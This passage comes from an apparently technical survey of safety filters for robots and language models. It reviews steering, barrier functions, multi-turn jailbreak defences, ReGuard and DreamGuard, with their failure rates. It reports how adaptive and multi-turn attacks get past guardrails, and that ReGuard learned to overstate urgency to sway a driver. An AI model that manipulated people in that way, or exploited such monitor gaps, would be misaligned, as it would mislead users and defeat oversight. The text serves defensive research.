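They also warn that long-term use could make drivers rely on the filter and keep them from improving their skills. A spending assistant could have a similar effect if its users stopped tracking their own bills.

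### Why latent value functions resist gradual correction

A gradual filter has to compare many slightly different actions to find which are safer, while a switch only has to check whether the proposed action is safe enough. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that value functions learned from images usually can't support this comparison between actions.

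The first is the safety margin, which for hazards such as spilled sweets is usually the output of a classifier. This output is nearly the same for most safe states and drops abruptly at the edge of the failure set. The resulting value function gives almost every action a similar high score until just before failure, so a gradual filter has no basis for intervening earlier.

Nakamura and colleagues support this with a theorem about steepness. Let $L_\ell$ be the steepest slope of the margin and $L_V$ that of the discounted value function, and suppose that two nearby states can move apart by at most a factor of $L_f$ in one step. If the discount factor $\gamma$ satisfies $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

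$$L_V \leq L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, for example, the value function can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin, so a smooth margin gives a smooth value function. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $L_f$, the condition fails and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem also doesn't show that a steep margin must give a steep value function, so that part of the argument relies on their experiments.

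The second reason is the training data. The network that estimates $Q$ usually learns from the fallback policy's actions. In the sweets task, that policy may never grasp the bag, so the network gets little training on the actions the task requires, and a gradual filter depends on its ratings of those actions.

LatentCBF changes how both the margin and $Q$ are trained. It adds a penalty when the margin doesn't change at a steady rate between safe and failed examples, which requires no extra labels. It also takes half of the trajectories used to train $Q$ from a task policy, which makes the filter less general because it has to be trained for a particular kind of task.

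In a simulated car that had to avoid two obstacles, the gradual filter changed the steering 45% less than a switch did when both used the smooth margin, and 13% less when both used the classifier. These percentages overstate the smooth margin's advantage, because the switch made larger changes with it than with the classifier. The gradual filter's average change was 1.1 with the smooth margin and 1.3 with the classifier.

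The evidence from a real robot arm is stronger. The arm had to lift an open bag of sweets, using a task policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Left the bag unlifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
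| Gradual, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF turned most of the prevented spills into successful lifts. From the position where the task policy consistently chose an unsafe grasp, LatentCBF succeeded in every trial, while the switch succeeded in 10%. From the position where the task policy varied its grasp, LatentCBF succeeded in only 40% of trials, because its corrections sometimes left the arm in situations the task policy hadn't learned to handle.

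The filter samples thousands of candidate actions, discards those that fail the check and keeps the one closest to the action the task policy proposed. It can rate 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds because it evaluates $Q$ directly. When the researchers instead predicted each outcome with the world model, the computer ran out of memory at 50 candidates.

A chatbot could do something similar by drafting several replies and sending the safe one closest to its first draft. But closeness is harder to define for messages than for steering angles. "Take a glass bowl" and "Take a metal bowl" differ by one word but can have different effects, while a long safety warning and a short one may have the same effect.

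### Refusal and recovery

Most guardrails on language models respond to danger by refusing. Pandya and colleagues object that such guardrails detect a problem without providing a way to recover from it. In control terms, refusal is the fallback policy, and how well it works depends on the situation.

Refusal works well when the harm depends on the AI's help, as with instructions for building a bomb. It works badly when the harm is already under way, or when the person will go ahead without the AI's help, using whatever they know. The table gives some invented examples.

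| Situation | Likely result of refusing | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A user says they have taken too many painkillers and asks what dose is dangerous | They may wait and see | Tell them to call emergency services now |
| A parent asks for a medicine dose but doesn't give the child's weight | They may guess | Ask for the weight, or refer them to the leaflet and a pharmacist |
| An AI agent has moved half the records in a database when the monitor flags its next step | The records stay split between two places | Restore the old arrangement and ask a person |

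The spending example shows that a better fallback also makes an assistant more useful. Suppose the only fallback is silence, after which users keep whatever commitments they have. The assistant can then safely recommend something only to users with no commitments, which is also the result when users may ignore every warning. A user with one commitment would never receive a recommendation, even with funds of 1,000, whereas funds of 1 would be enough if the fallback were warnings.

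There are good reasons to refuse in some unclear cases. A refusal is predictable and easy to test, whereas recovery advice can be wrong, especially when the AI can't see what is happening. For example, telling someone to pour water on a kitchen fire would be dangerous if the pan contained oil. Recovery advice can also give a hostile user information that a refusal would withhold. A designer should therefore compare the $Q$ of refusing with the $Q$ of each alternative, using the same assumptions about the user. Asking a question is often a good compromise if there is time to wait for an answer, because it reveals more about the situation without committing the user to anything.

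Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the recovery policy together. They report that in simulation this balances safety and task success better than guardrails that only flag and block.

### Does filtering cost performance?

A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy can run through it without interference. At its task, the system loses only what it could have gained by acting unsafely.

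Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to two competing robots in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In their main example, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

Their theorem concerns *Nash equilibria*, pairs of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If both robots have perfect filters, any equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. Suppose one robot could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. It could then propose the same actions in the filtered game, where the filter would not change them, and gain just as much, so the filtered game could not have been at an equilibrium.

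The theorem assumes that both players act safely, so it doesn't rule out losing to a reckless opponent. It also assumes perfect filters. A learned filter may block safe actions, including those the best policy uses, or allow unsafe ones. Wu and colleagues leave the effect of these errors open.

Their experiments used learned filters, and the results depended heavily on when they introduced the filter. Their method trains the task policy with the filter already in place. They compared it with four standard ways of training a single policy to be both safe and competitive, and then added the same filter to those policies after training. The table shows the results for a version of the game with one attacker and one defender. A game counts as safe if the robot committed no violation.

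| Training method | Games won: no filter | Games won: filter added later | Safe games: no filter | Safe games: filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the training game at any violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Penalty adjusted during training | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

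The policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and played safely in 87.9%. Adding the filter after training made three of the four other policies win less often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In the version where both robots attack, the added filter improved safety for all four policies and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

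The robots also played against a human opponent, with ten rounds in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven of its ten attacks and stopped the human in seven of its ten defences. The best alternative succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but with so few rounds the difference is only weak evidence that training with the filter works better.

Pandya and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can wrap their guardrail around any finished model. Such a guardrail may still prevent harm, but these results suggest that a model that has never encountered it may work around it clumsily. Training with the filter is also risky, because a policy that has always had a filter to catch its mistakes may never learn to avoid them. Removing the filter later, or using it where its $Q$ is wrong, could then be more dangerous than if the policy had learned some caution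 itself. Wu and colleagues did not report how their policy behaves without its filter.

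## Tests with language models and AI agents

Researchers have applied parts of this theory to language models, where one step of the analysis can be a single token, a turn of conversation, or an action such as removing an item from a shopping cart. The choice of step determines who else can act between steps, because a user can do almost anything between two turns but nobody interrupts the model between two tokens.

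### Steering text token by token

Karnik and Bansal analyse how a model writes a single reply. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube. Its state is the list of numbers that represents the latest token at the network's 20th layer. The exact state would include everything the model has stored about the text so far, but that grows with every token.

A classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines the failure set. If the classifier gives the text so far a probability $c$ of being offensive, the safety margin is $0.5 - c$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a margin of −0.3. The user does nothing after writing the prompt, so the analysis has no later human actions to guard against.

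The learned value is the smallest margin that will occur before the reply ends if nobody intervenes and the model always picks its most likely next token (greedy decoding). A negative value therefore means that the model will write something offensive if left alone. Karnik and Bansal call such a reply inevitable, but a negative value doesn't show that it is unavoidable in the sense used for the car, where even the best action can't prevent a crash. In their own tests, steering prevented offensive text in most of the replies that would otherwise have contained it.

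They trained one version on the discounted safety equation with a discount factor of 0.99, and a simpler version to predict only the margin at the end of the reply. The table compares both with two earlier methods for steering hidden states, SaP and RE-Control, on replies by Llama2-7b.

| Monitor | Offensive replies flagged | Harmless replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
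| BRT-Align, discounted equation | 98% | 75% |
| BRT-Align, final margin only | 96% | 84% |

The two older methods don't work as monitors here, because one flags almost everything and the other flags nothing. BRT-Align is much better, but it would still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. In one test set, Llama2-7b wrote something offensive for 14% of the prompts. If the rates in the table held there, about 61% of the discounted version's alarms would be false.

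The discounted version first flagged an offensive reply at around the 7th to 12th token on average, depending on the model, and the simpler version at around the 10th to 29th. This difference is expected because the discounted version learns from the worst moment of a reply, while the simpler one learns only from its end.

The program steers a reply when the value falls to a threshold. It samples random changes to the hidden state within a fixed radius and applies the one with the highest value. The table gives the results for the discounted version. The first three percentage columns cover only prompts that led to offensive replies without steering, and the last two cover all prompts.

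| Model | Made safe by SaP | Made safe by RE-Control | Made safe by BRT-Align | All replies safe: no steering | All replies safe: BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

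The overall gains are smaller than expected from the rescue rates. With gpt-oss-20b, 1.9% of replies were offensive without steering. Rescuing 67% of them should have raised the safe share to about 99.4%, but it reached only 98.3%. The other four models show a similar gap. False alarms may have led the program to alter harmless replies and make some of them offensive. This explanation is uncertain because the two sets of figures also cover different numbers of training runs.

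Karnik and Bansal describe their filter as making minimal changes, but its steering rule picks the change with the highest value within the radius, not the smallest sufficient one. For Qwen2-1.5B, they chose a radius of 100, although the longest hidden state they measured had a length of 80. Such large changes can damage the text. One of their examples is an inoffensive but meaningless steered reply that asks how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

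The same tweet classifier supplied the training signal and judged the results, so the program may partly have learned what the classifier overlooks. Karnik and Bansal also chose the threshold and radius using one of the sets they tested on. Their method is promising as an early warning of offensive language, but they acknowledge that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and other dangers would need different failure sets.

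### Learned barrier functions

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses control barrier functions instead of a value function. The state is again the hidden state at layer 20, and the filter acts by changing it. A separate safety classifier labels whole replies as harmful or harmless, and a small network learns a barrier $b$ that should be negative for the hidden states of harmful replies.

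Every token gets the label of its whole reply, so if a 200-token reply is harmful, all 200 hidden states are labeled unsafe, including those from an innocuous first sentence. The barrier therefore learns something like a forecast of whether the reply will turn out harmful, much as BRT-Align's simpler version does.

Suppose the hidden state was $h_{t-1}$ at the previous token and is now $h_t$, where the barrier is negative. The filter replaces the latest movement, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, with the closest movement $u$ that satisfies

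$$\nabla b(h_t) \cdot u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \geq 0$$

The first term is how fast the barrier value would rise, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it must rise when it is negative. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number equal to its barrier value, and the model moves it from 0.5 to −0.2, a change of −0.7. The condition requires the change $u$ to be at least $0.2\alpha$ instead. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the filter sets the new state to 0.502, which cancels the dangerous movement and adds almost nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, it sets the state to 0.7.

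The condition has an exact solution, so the filter needs no search. On Qwen2-1.5B, each correction took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for SaP in its slower setting.

A designer may want to train separate barriers for different harms and satisfy all of them. Tran and colleagues combine $K$ barriers into one smooth function,

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k(h)}$$

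which is never larger than the smallest of them. Suppose fourteen barriers all have a value of 0.02 and $\kappa$ is 100. Then $B$ is $0.02 - \ln(14)/100$, or about −0.006, so the filter intervenes slightly before any single barrier requires it. In a test with fourteen categories of harm, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.8% of prompts without a filter. A barrier for a single category reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all fourteen together reduced it to 0.9%.

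Tran and colleagues also tested whether the filter withstands prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They trained the barriers on data from nine attack methods, then tested them with the same methods on held-out harmful requests. They also tested a tenth method, which adapts to the defended model and was not used in training.

| Model | Known attacks: no filter | Known attacks: filter | Adaptive attack: no filter | Adaptive attack: filter |
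|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The filter stopped nearly all the known attacks, but its protection against the unfamiliar one varied widely. With Gemma, the results of the adaptive attack also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

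At the chosen strength of $\alpha = 0.01$, the filter hardly affected general knowledge or the refusal of harmless requests. A higher strength gives better protection but causes many more refusals of harmless prompts. On Qwen2-1.5B, $\alpha = 1$ reduced the adaptive attack's success to 3% but raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones from 28% to 77%.

Even at the lower strength, the share of school maths problems that Qwen2-1.5B solved fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The other three models lost less than two percentage points. Three other ways of changing the same layer caused almost the same loss in Qwen2-1.5B, and making the filter ten times weaker didn't help. The cause may therefore be some shared feature of the experiment rather than the barrier itself.

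The theory behind the filter covers the corrected movement of the hidden state but not the meaning of the resulting text, and it assumes that the model's next steps are close to what a simple local approximation predicts. The adaptive attacks show that a reply can stay inside the learned safe region and still be harmful if the barrier's boundary is in the wrong place.

### Barriers for whole conversations

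A filter that checks single replies can miss a user who builds up to a harmful request over several turns. Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu developed a neural barrier function (NBF) for this problem. It represents the conversation as a list of numbers and checks it against a learned boundary around the safe region. The failure is a harmful reply and the user's messages affect every step, so this setting is closer to the game between a human and an AI than token-level steering is.

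*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with several others, including this barrier. Each defence was tested on Llama-3.1-8B against seven automated multi-turn attack methods, each with 120 harmful goals. In the table, the lowest and highest figures are for the least and most successful attack methods. The last column shows the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model answered in full.

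| Defence | Attack success: average | Lowest | Highest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 45.0% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| NBF | 50.6% | 7.5% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 10.0% | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% | 93.3% |

NBF protected the model well against some attack methods and barely against others. It cut one method's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5%, but another's only from 90.8% to 85.8%. Miah and colleagues also measured how much effort an attacker needs per success. NBF multiplied that effort by 31 for one method, but by less than two for five of the seven.

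STAIR and TRACE have the model reason about a request before answering. TRACE makes the model list signs of manipulation in the conversation, then assess an innocent and a hostile explanation of what the user wants. The model then rates the risk from 1 to 5 and answers normally, answers cautiously or refuses. The two explanations resemble the possible minds that an AI has to consider in Bajcsy and Fisac's game, although TRACE doesn't compute what a user with either intention would do next.

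Evidence from attacked conversations fits the idea that danger builds up over time. TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of their first turns and 85% of their seventh turns, but hardly any in harmless conversations of similar length.

This comparison somewhat favours TRACE, because Miah and colleagues built it and trained it on five of the seven attack methods. But TRACE also did better on the other two, where attacks succeeded in 20% and 19% of cases, compared with 74% and 32% for NBF. The main lesson for control-based defences is that a boundary learned from some conversations may be wrong for others.

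### ReGuard learns to drive from text

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), the closest counterpart to a full safety filter for a language model. It learns an action value and a fallback policy. They define failure by outcomes in the world instead of by the wording of a message.

In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car past two round obstacles, with no human taking part. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and can't brake. Every half second, the model receives a description of the car's position, its heading and the distances to the obstacles and road edges, then chooses left, straight or right. Failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

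The car's turning radius is 12 metres, so a car heading straight for the edge of the road has to begin turning at least 12 metres away. It takes almost four decisions to come parallel with the edge. A check of only the next half second, or 5 metres, would detect the danger too late.

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a new use for its output. A language model normally gives every possible next token a score that reflects how likely it is. Pandya and colleagues retrained these scores to serve as action values, so the score of "left" estimates how safe it is to turn left. They also wanted the car to arrive, so they added a goal to the equation. Without the discount, it becomes

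$$Q(z,a) = \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max\big\{g(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\}\Big\}$$

where $s'$ is the car's next position and heading, $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest hazard, and $g$ is positive once the car has reached the goal. The value is positive only if the car is at the goal or can still get there without failing on the way. A negative value can therefore mean a coming crash, or just that the car will never arrive.

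| System choosing the direction | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that system | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
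| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard did nearly as well from text as the first system did with the exact numbers. Its lead over the general-purpose models is less informative, because only ReGuard was trained on this task, for 66 hours. The general-purpose models are also old by October 2026, and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

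The two other trained language models make a fairer comparison. One was trained with an AI judge that decided whether each individual choice would keep the car safe. It failed in more than half its attempts, evidently because the judge was bad at predicting consequences. The other was trained to copy the answers of the system with exact information, and it slightly outperformed ReGuard. So copying the solution may be the better way to train a language model when designers can already solve the physical problem. ReGuard's method is more useful when they have only a simulator that reports failures.

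A serious weakness of ReGuard's monitor is that it overestimates its own fallback policy. When the fallback could keep the car safe after a proposed action, the monitor correctly passed the action 99% of the time. When the fallback would fail, the monitor detected this only 56% of the time and otherwise passed the action as safe. The guarantee depends on judging correctly whether the fallback will work, as explained for safety filters in general. GPT-5 had the opposite problem. It detected 92% of the unsafe actions but also rejected nearly all the safe ones.

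### ReGuard and output classifiers

Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive and used ReGuard only as a filter. They applied the same filter, without retraining, to three models of increasing size. With each model, ReGuard led to a higher rate of safe arrivals than the rival guardrails did.

The main method used for comparison was based on LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard cannot judge steering, so the researchers trained an equivalent classifier on 200,000 driving decisions, each labeled by whether the next position was a failure. The classifier could not suggest an alternative action, so its only response to danger was to stop.

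This version brought the car to its goal no more often than the unprotected model did. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because its alarms ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the alarms came too late.

The test supports looking further ahead and training the monitor together with its fallback. It is weaker evidence against classifiers in general, because Pandya and colleagues didn't include one that learned from the eventual outcome of each decision. Such a classifier would detect danger earlier, and its labels would be close to the sign of ReGuard's action value.

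### A shopping cart with a deadline

The second setting is a simulated online shop. The cart holds up to ten items, and its total starts above the user's budget of \$50. The agent can remove up to five items, one at a time, before checkout. The agent's state comes from a text version of the web page. A run fails if the total at checkout is over budget.

A constructed example shows why this needs foresight. Suppose the ten items cost \$30, \$25, \$20, \$15, \$12, \$10, \$8, \$6, \$5 and \$4, for a total of \$135. If the agent removes the five most expensive items, the total falls to \$33, which leaves \$17 to spare. If it removes the \$4 item first, its other four removals can still bring the total down to \$41. If it then removes the \$5 item as well, the lowest total it can reach is \$51. The second mistake makes failure unavoidable with three removals left before checkout, even though each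 removal lowers the total and looks like progress.

ReGuard kept the total under budget from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without any special training. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters succeeded from five, four and five. With only eight carts, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o's result suggests that a general-purpose model may not need a trained value function when the task is familiar and the arithmetic is simple. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had seen many similar shopping pages in training. The user also makes no decisions in this setting. They buy nothing more, don't object to losing the \$30 item and can't put it back in the cart.

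### Advice to a simulated driver

Only the third setting involves a simulated person who acts on what the AI writes. The road is the same, but ReGuard now gives advice in full sentences, and a driver played by another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, chooses the direction. One version of the driver has no special instructions. The other follows advice only if the message sounds very urgent, and otherwise chooses a direction other than the one recommended.

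The method needs some changes to handle sentences. Each token counts as an action, but the car moves only when the sentence ends, so the margin doesn't change within a sentence. The researchers applied no discount between tokens, so that length alone wouldn't affect how a sentence is evaluated. They also limited each choice to tokens that were reasonably likely under the original model.

Engineers usually keep a retrained model's language sensible by penalising departures from the original model. Here, such a penalty would have changed the action values so that zero no longer separated safe from unsafe. Pandya and colleagues instead generated advice by adding each word's safety value, multiplied by 38, to its score from the original model. Suppose the original model gives one word a score of 24 and another 22, and their safety values are 0.2 and 0.3. The combined scores are 31.6 and 33.4,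 so if these are the only choices, the probability of the second word rises from 12% to 86%.

The table shows how often the car reached its goal safely. In the first two rows, the driver receives advice at every step. In the last two, ReGuard gives advice only when the driver's intended action looks dangerous.

| Advice | Ordinary driver | Driver who needs urgency |
|---|---|---|
| From the original Llama-3.2-1B, at every step | 82.4% | 42.9% |
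| From ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 53.3% |
| None | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| From ReGuard, when needed | 64.2% | 41.6% |

Training improved the advice most for the difficult driver. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, supplied by the system with exact information. The experiment therefore tests whether ReGuard can persuade a driver, but not whether it can work out what the driver should do. Having the manoeuvre in the prompt also explains why the untrained model did so well with the ordinary driver.

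The prompt also made persuasion easier by specifying when a driver would listen only to urgent messages. A real assistant would have to learn this from the driver's reactions, perhaps after the driver ignored a warning. In the last row, ReGuard also had access to the driver's intended action before the car moved, but real drivers don't report each turn half a second in advance.

ReGuard learned to emphasise the danger and put its recommendation in capitals for the driver who needed urgency. This is a mild example of the concern about manipulation raised earlier, because the training rewarded whatever wording led to a safe outcome, whether or not the situation was urgent. ReGuard intervened in 72% of steps with this driver, and real people would probably start to ignore an assistant that gave urgent warnings so often. The simulated driver did not become less responsive, because its instructions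 stayed fixed.

The driver is also much more predictable than a person. ReGuard trained against the same language model it later advised, so the results don't show how it would cope with a driver who misunderstood the advice or changed their mind. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many settings lack. A simulator of people would be especially hard to check.

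### Predicting risk without finding a way out

An AI agent that uses software tools can cause harm through a series of ordinary-looking steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file, but the earlier ones make that possible.

DreamGuard's state is a fixed-length summary of the agent's instructions, actions and observations. A small recurrent network updates this summary at each step. When the agent proposes an action, a world model predicts the next state. The program then estimates whether the action would cause immediate harm and whether the run as a whole is heading toward harm. It allows, holds or blocks the action.

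Both estimates come from recorded runs in which people had checked which step first caused harm. For the longer-term estimate, a step $k$ steps before the harm receives a target of $e^{-(k-1)/\rho}$, up to some maximum distance. If $\rho$ is 3, for example, the target is 1 for the step just before the harm and about 0.37 four steps before it. Steps in harmless runs receive a target of zero.

These targets describe what the recorded agents went on to do, not what an agent could still do to stay safe. In the internal file example, an agent that has moved the file to the workspace can still avoid failure by not creating the link, so an exact safety filter would allow the move and block only the link. DreamGuard may stop the agent earlier because similar moves often came before leaks. Stopping early gives some protection if a later check fails, but it also interrupts agents that would have stopped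 on their own.

The table shows the results on four collections of agent runs. The researchers trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on the first collection, then used it unchanged on the others.

| Collection | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

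On SafetyDrift, where risk builds gradually, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. This test set seems small, because every detection rate reported on it is a multiple of 1/27. On the other test sets, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the dangerous runs, and on AgentDojo it interrupted nearly a third of the safe ones. On ASSE-Security, it intervened before the harmful step in only 35% of dangerous runs.

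DreamGuard's main advantage is speed. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for a rival that uses a language model to predict consequences. Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a live agent based on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The safety rate was 73% and the agent kept a task utility of 90%, the best balance among the guardrails they compared.

Without its prediction of the next state, DreamGuard interrupted 25.4% of safe ASSE-Security runs, up from 9.8%. So a world model can improve a monitor even when it isn't used to compute a safety value. But DreamGuard's only fallback policy is to stop the agent, and Lin and colleagues leave the search for safer replacement actions to future work.

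### How much of the game each test keeps

Each of these systems keeps some parts of Bajcsy and Fisac's game and drops others.

| System | State | What the safety score represents | Human side in the tests | Response to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align | One token's hidden state | Worst margin if the model writes on unaided | A prompt | Changes the hidden state |
| Barrier Steering | One token's hidden state | Likeness to states from harmful replies | A prompt, sometimes hostile | Changes the hidden state |
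| NBF | Summary of the conversation | Position relative to a learned boundary | Automated attackers over several turns | Filters the conversation |
| ReGuard, driving and shopping | Text description of the situation | Worst margin if the AI acts as safely as it can | None | Chooses a safer action |
| ReGuard, advice | Text description of the situation | The same, given how the simulated driver responds | One fixed language model | Gives safer advice |
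| DreamGuard | Summary of the agent's run | Risk in similar recorded runs | Task instructions | Holds or blocks the action |

ReGuard keeps the most of reachability analysis, because its value function accounts for what the AI could still do to avoid failure. But ReGuard has no virtual adversary, so it finds the best advice for a particular driver rather than advice that would work for every driver whose actions stay within a given bound. Pandya and colleagues mention a worst-case version for an AI that is unsure of the true state, but they do not compute it.

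The other systems don't solve the game against an adversarial human either. In Karnik and Bansal's system, the human doesn't act after the prompt, and Lin and colleagues learn from recordings. Tran and colleagues train on hostile prompts but don't compute the worst response to each action. Miah and colleagues' attackers respond to what the model writes, but they search for failures during a test, and a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. Their description of NBF mentions no virtual adversary. None of the experiments measured outcomes for real users.

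A worst-case version of the driving test would need a bound on how the driver can respond to advice. If the bound allowed the driver to ignore all advice, the driver could always steer off the road, and no advice from ReGuard could make any state before the goal safe. If it assumed that drivers obey every warning, ReGuard would in effect control the car. An intermediate bound might allow the driver to ignore one warning and drive straight on for another half second. A car heading for the edge of the road would then need 17 metres of room instead of 12, and each further ignored warning would add 5 metres. Researchers would have to observe how real drivers respond to warnings to decide how many ignored warnings the bound should allow.

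## What the guarantees cover

Filters often reduced failures in these tests, but none had a proof that covered every user behaviour the designer allowed for. Bajcsy and Fisac's theory includes a theorem meant to provide such a proof. However, its premises are hard to meet in conversation, and its conclusion is about what the AI represents, which can differ from what happens to the person.

### The filter theorem

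Let $\Delta(z,a)$ be the safety monitor's output for action $a$ in latent state $z$. It should be negative if the fallback policy could no longer guarantee safety after that action. Bajcsy and Fisac suppose that the AI starts in a state $z_0$ where the fallback policy's own first action passes the check:

$$\Delta(z_0, \pi_{\text{fallback}}(z_0)) \geq 0$$

Under the theorem's conditions, the latent state never enters the inferred failure set, no matter what the task policy proposes or what the person does within the human action bound.

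The theorem is stated without proof, and the requirement that the monitor accurately predict whether the fallback will succeed appears only in the text after it. This requirement matters because a monitor that passed everything would protect nobody. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes a valid monitor an explicit condition of its version of the theorem. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) calls the result the "universal safety filter theorem" and applies it to requirements about the order and timing of events.

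The proof is short for a filter that switches to the fallback whenever a proposed action fails the check. A state is *recoverable* if using the fallback policy from then on would avoid failure, whatever the person did within the bound. For the spending assistant, a state is recoverable if warnings alone would keep the user out of debt.

1. At the start, the fallback's action passes the check. If the monitor is right, the starting state is recoverable.
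2. If a proposed action passes the check in a recoverable state, the fallback can still avoid failure afterwards, whatever the person does. The next state is therefore recoverable.
3. If the proposed action fails the check, the filter uses the fallback. The fallback was already able to avoid failure from here, so it still can after one round of being used. The next state is again recoverable.
4. By repeating steps 2 and 3, every later state is recoverable. A recoverable state can't be a failure, so the interaction never fails.

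The monitor doesn't have to be exact for this argument to work, because step 3 still holds when it raises false alarms, although these make the AI less useful. But step 2 fails if the monitor even once passes something it should have flagged.

### Testing the premises

The theorem covers only interactions that start in a recoverable state, and a chatbot can't choose when people turn to it. Someone may open the spending app with no funds and three commitments, or ask about the metal bowl after pressing start. The AI also has the least information about its user at the beginning, so a cautious monitor may reject a starting state that is actually recoverable. The AI can ask questions until the check passes, but the theorem doesn't cover the interaction until then.

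The monitor must also never wrongly pass an action that the task policy could propose. ReGuard's monitor passed 44% of the actions after which its fallback would fail, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even a much lower error rate on randomly chosen actions, such as one in 10,000, may be misleading. A task policy trained with the filter in place could learn to propose exactly the actions that the monitor wrongly passes, if they earn more reward than the safe ones.

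Step 2 depends on the world model, because the actual next state has to be among those the monitor considered. This step fails if the encoder omits the danger or the model predicts the wrong future. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that in practice a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and enough time to detect a danger and switch. A spending assistant that learns of a purchase a week later doesn't have up-to-date estimates.

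If the person acts outside the human action bound, the guarantee stops holding, but it can hold again later. Suppose the bound only allows users to obey warnings, and a user with funds of 1 and two commitments ignores a warning. Their funds fall to 0, but obeying the next warning would still keep them out of debt, so the theorem applies again from this new state. If they ignore that warning too, they go into debt.

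Leaving the conversation is also a human action. A user with funds of 1 and three commitments is recoverable only because the assistant can send a warning next turn. If they close the app and keep their commitments, they run out of money. A bound that includes leaving at any moment is more realistic for most chatbots, but it requires the AI to keep users in states that are safe without further advice.

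### Safe in the latent state, unsafe in the world

Even if every premise holds, the theorem only keeps the latent state out of the inferred failure set. Two more assumptions are necessary to conclude that nobody comes to harm:

- The true state of the world and the person is always among the possibilities that the latent state allows.
- The inferred failure set contains every latent state for which at least one of those possibilities is a real failure.

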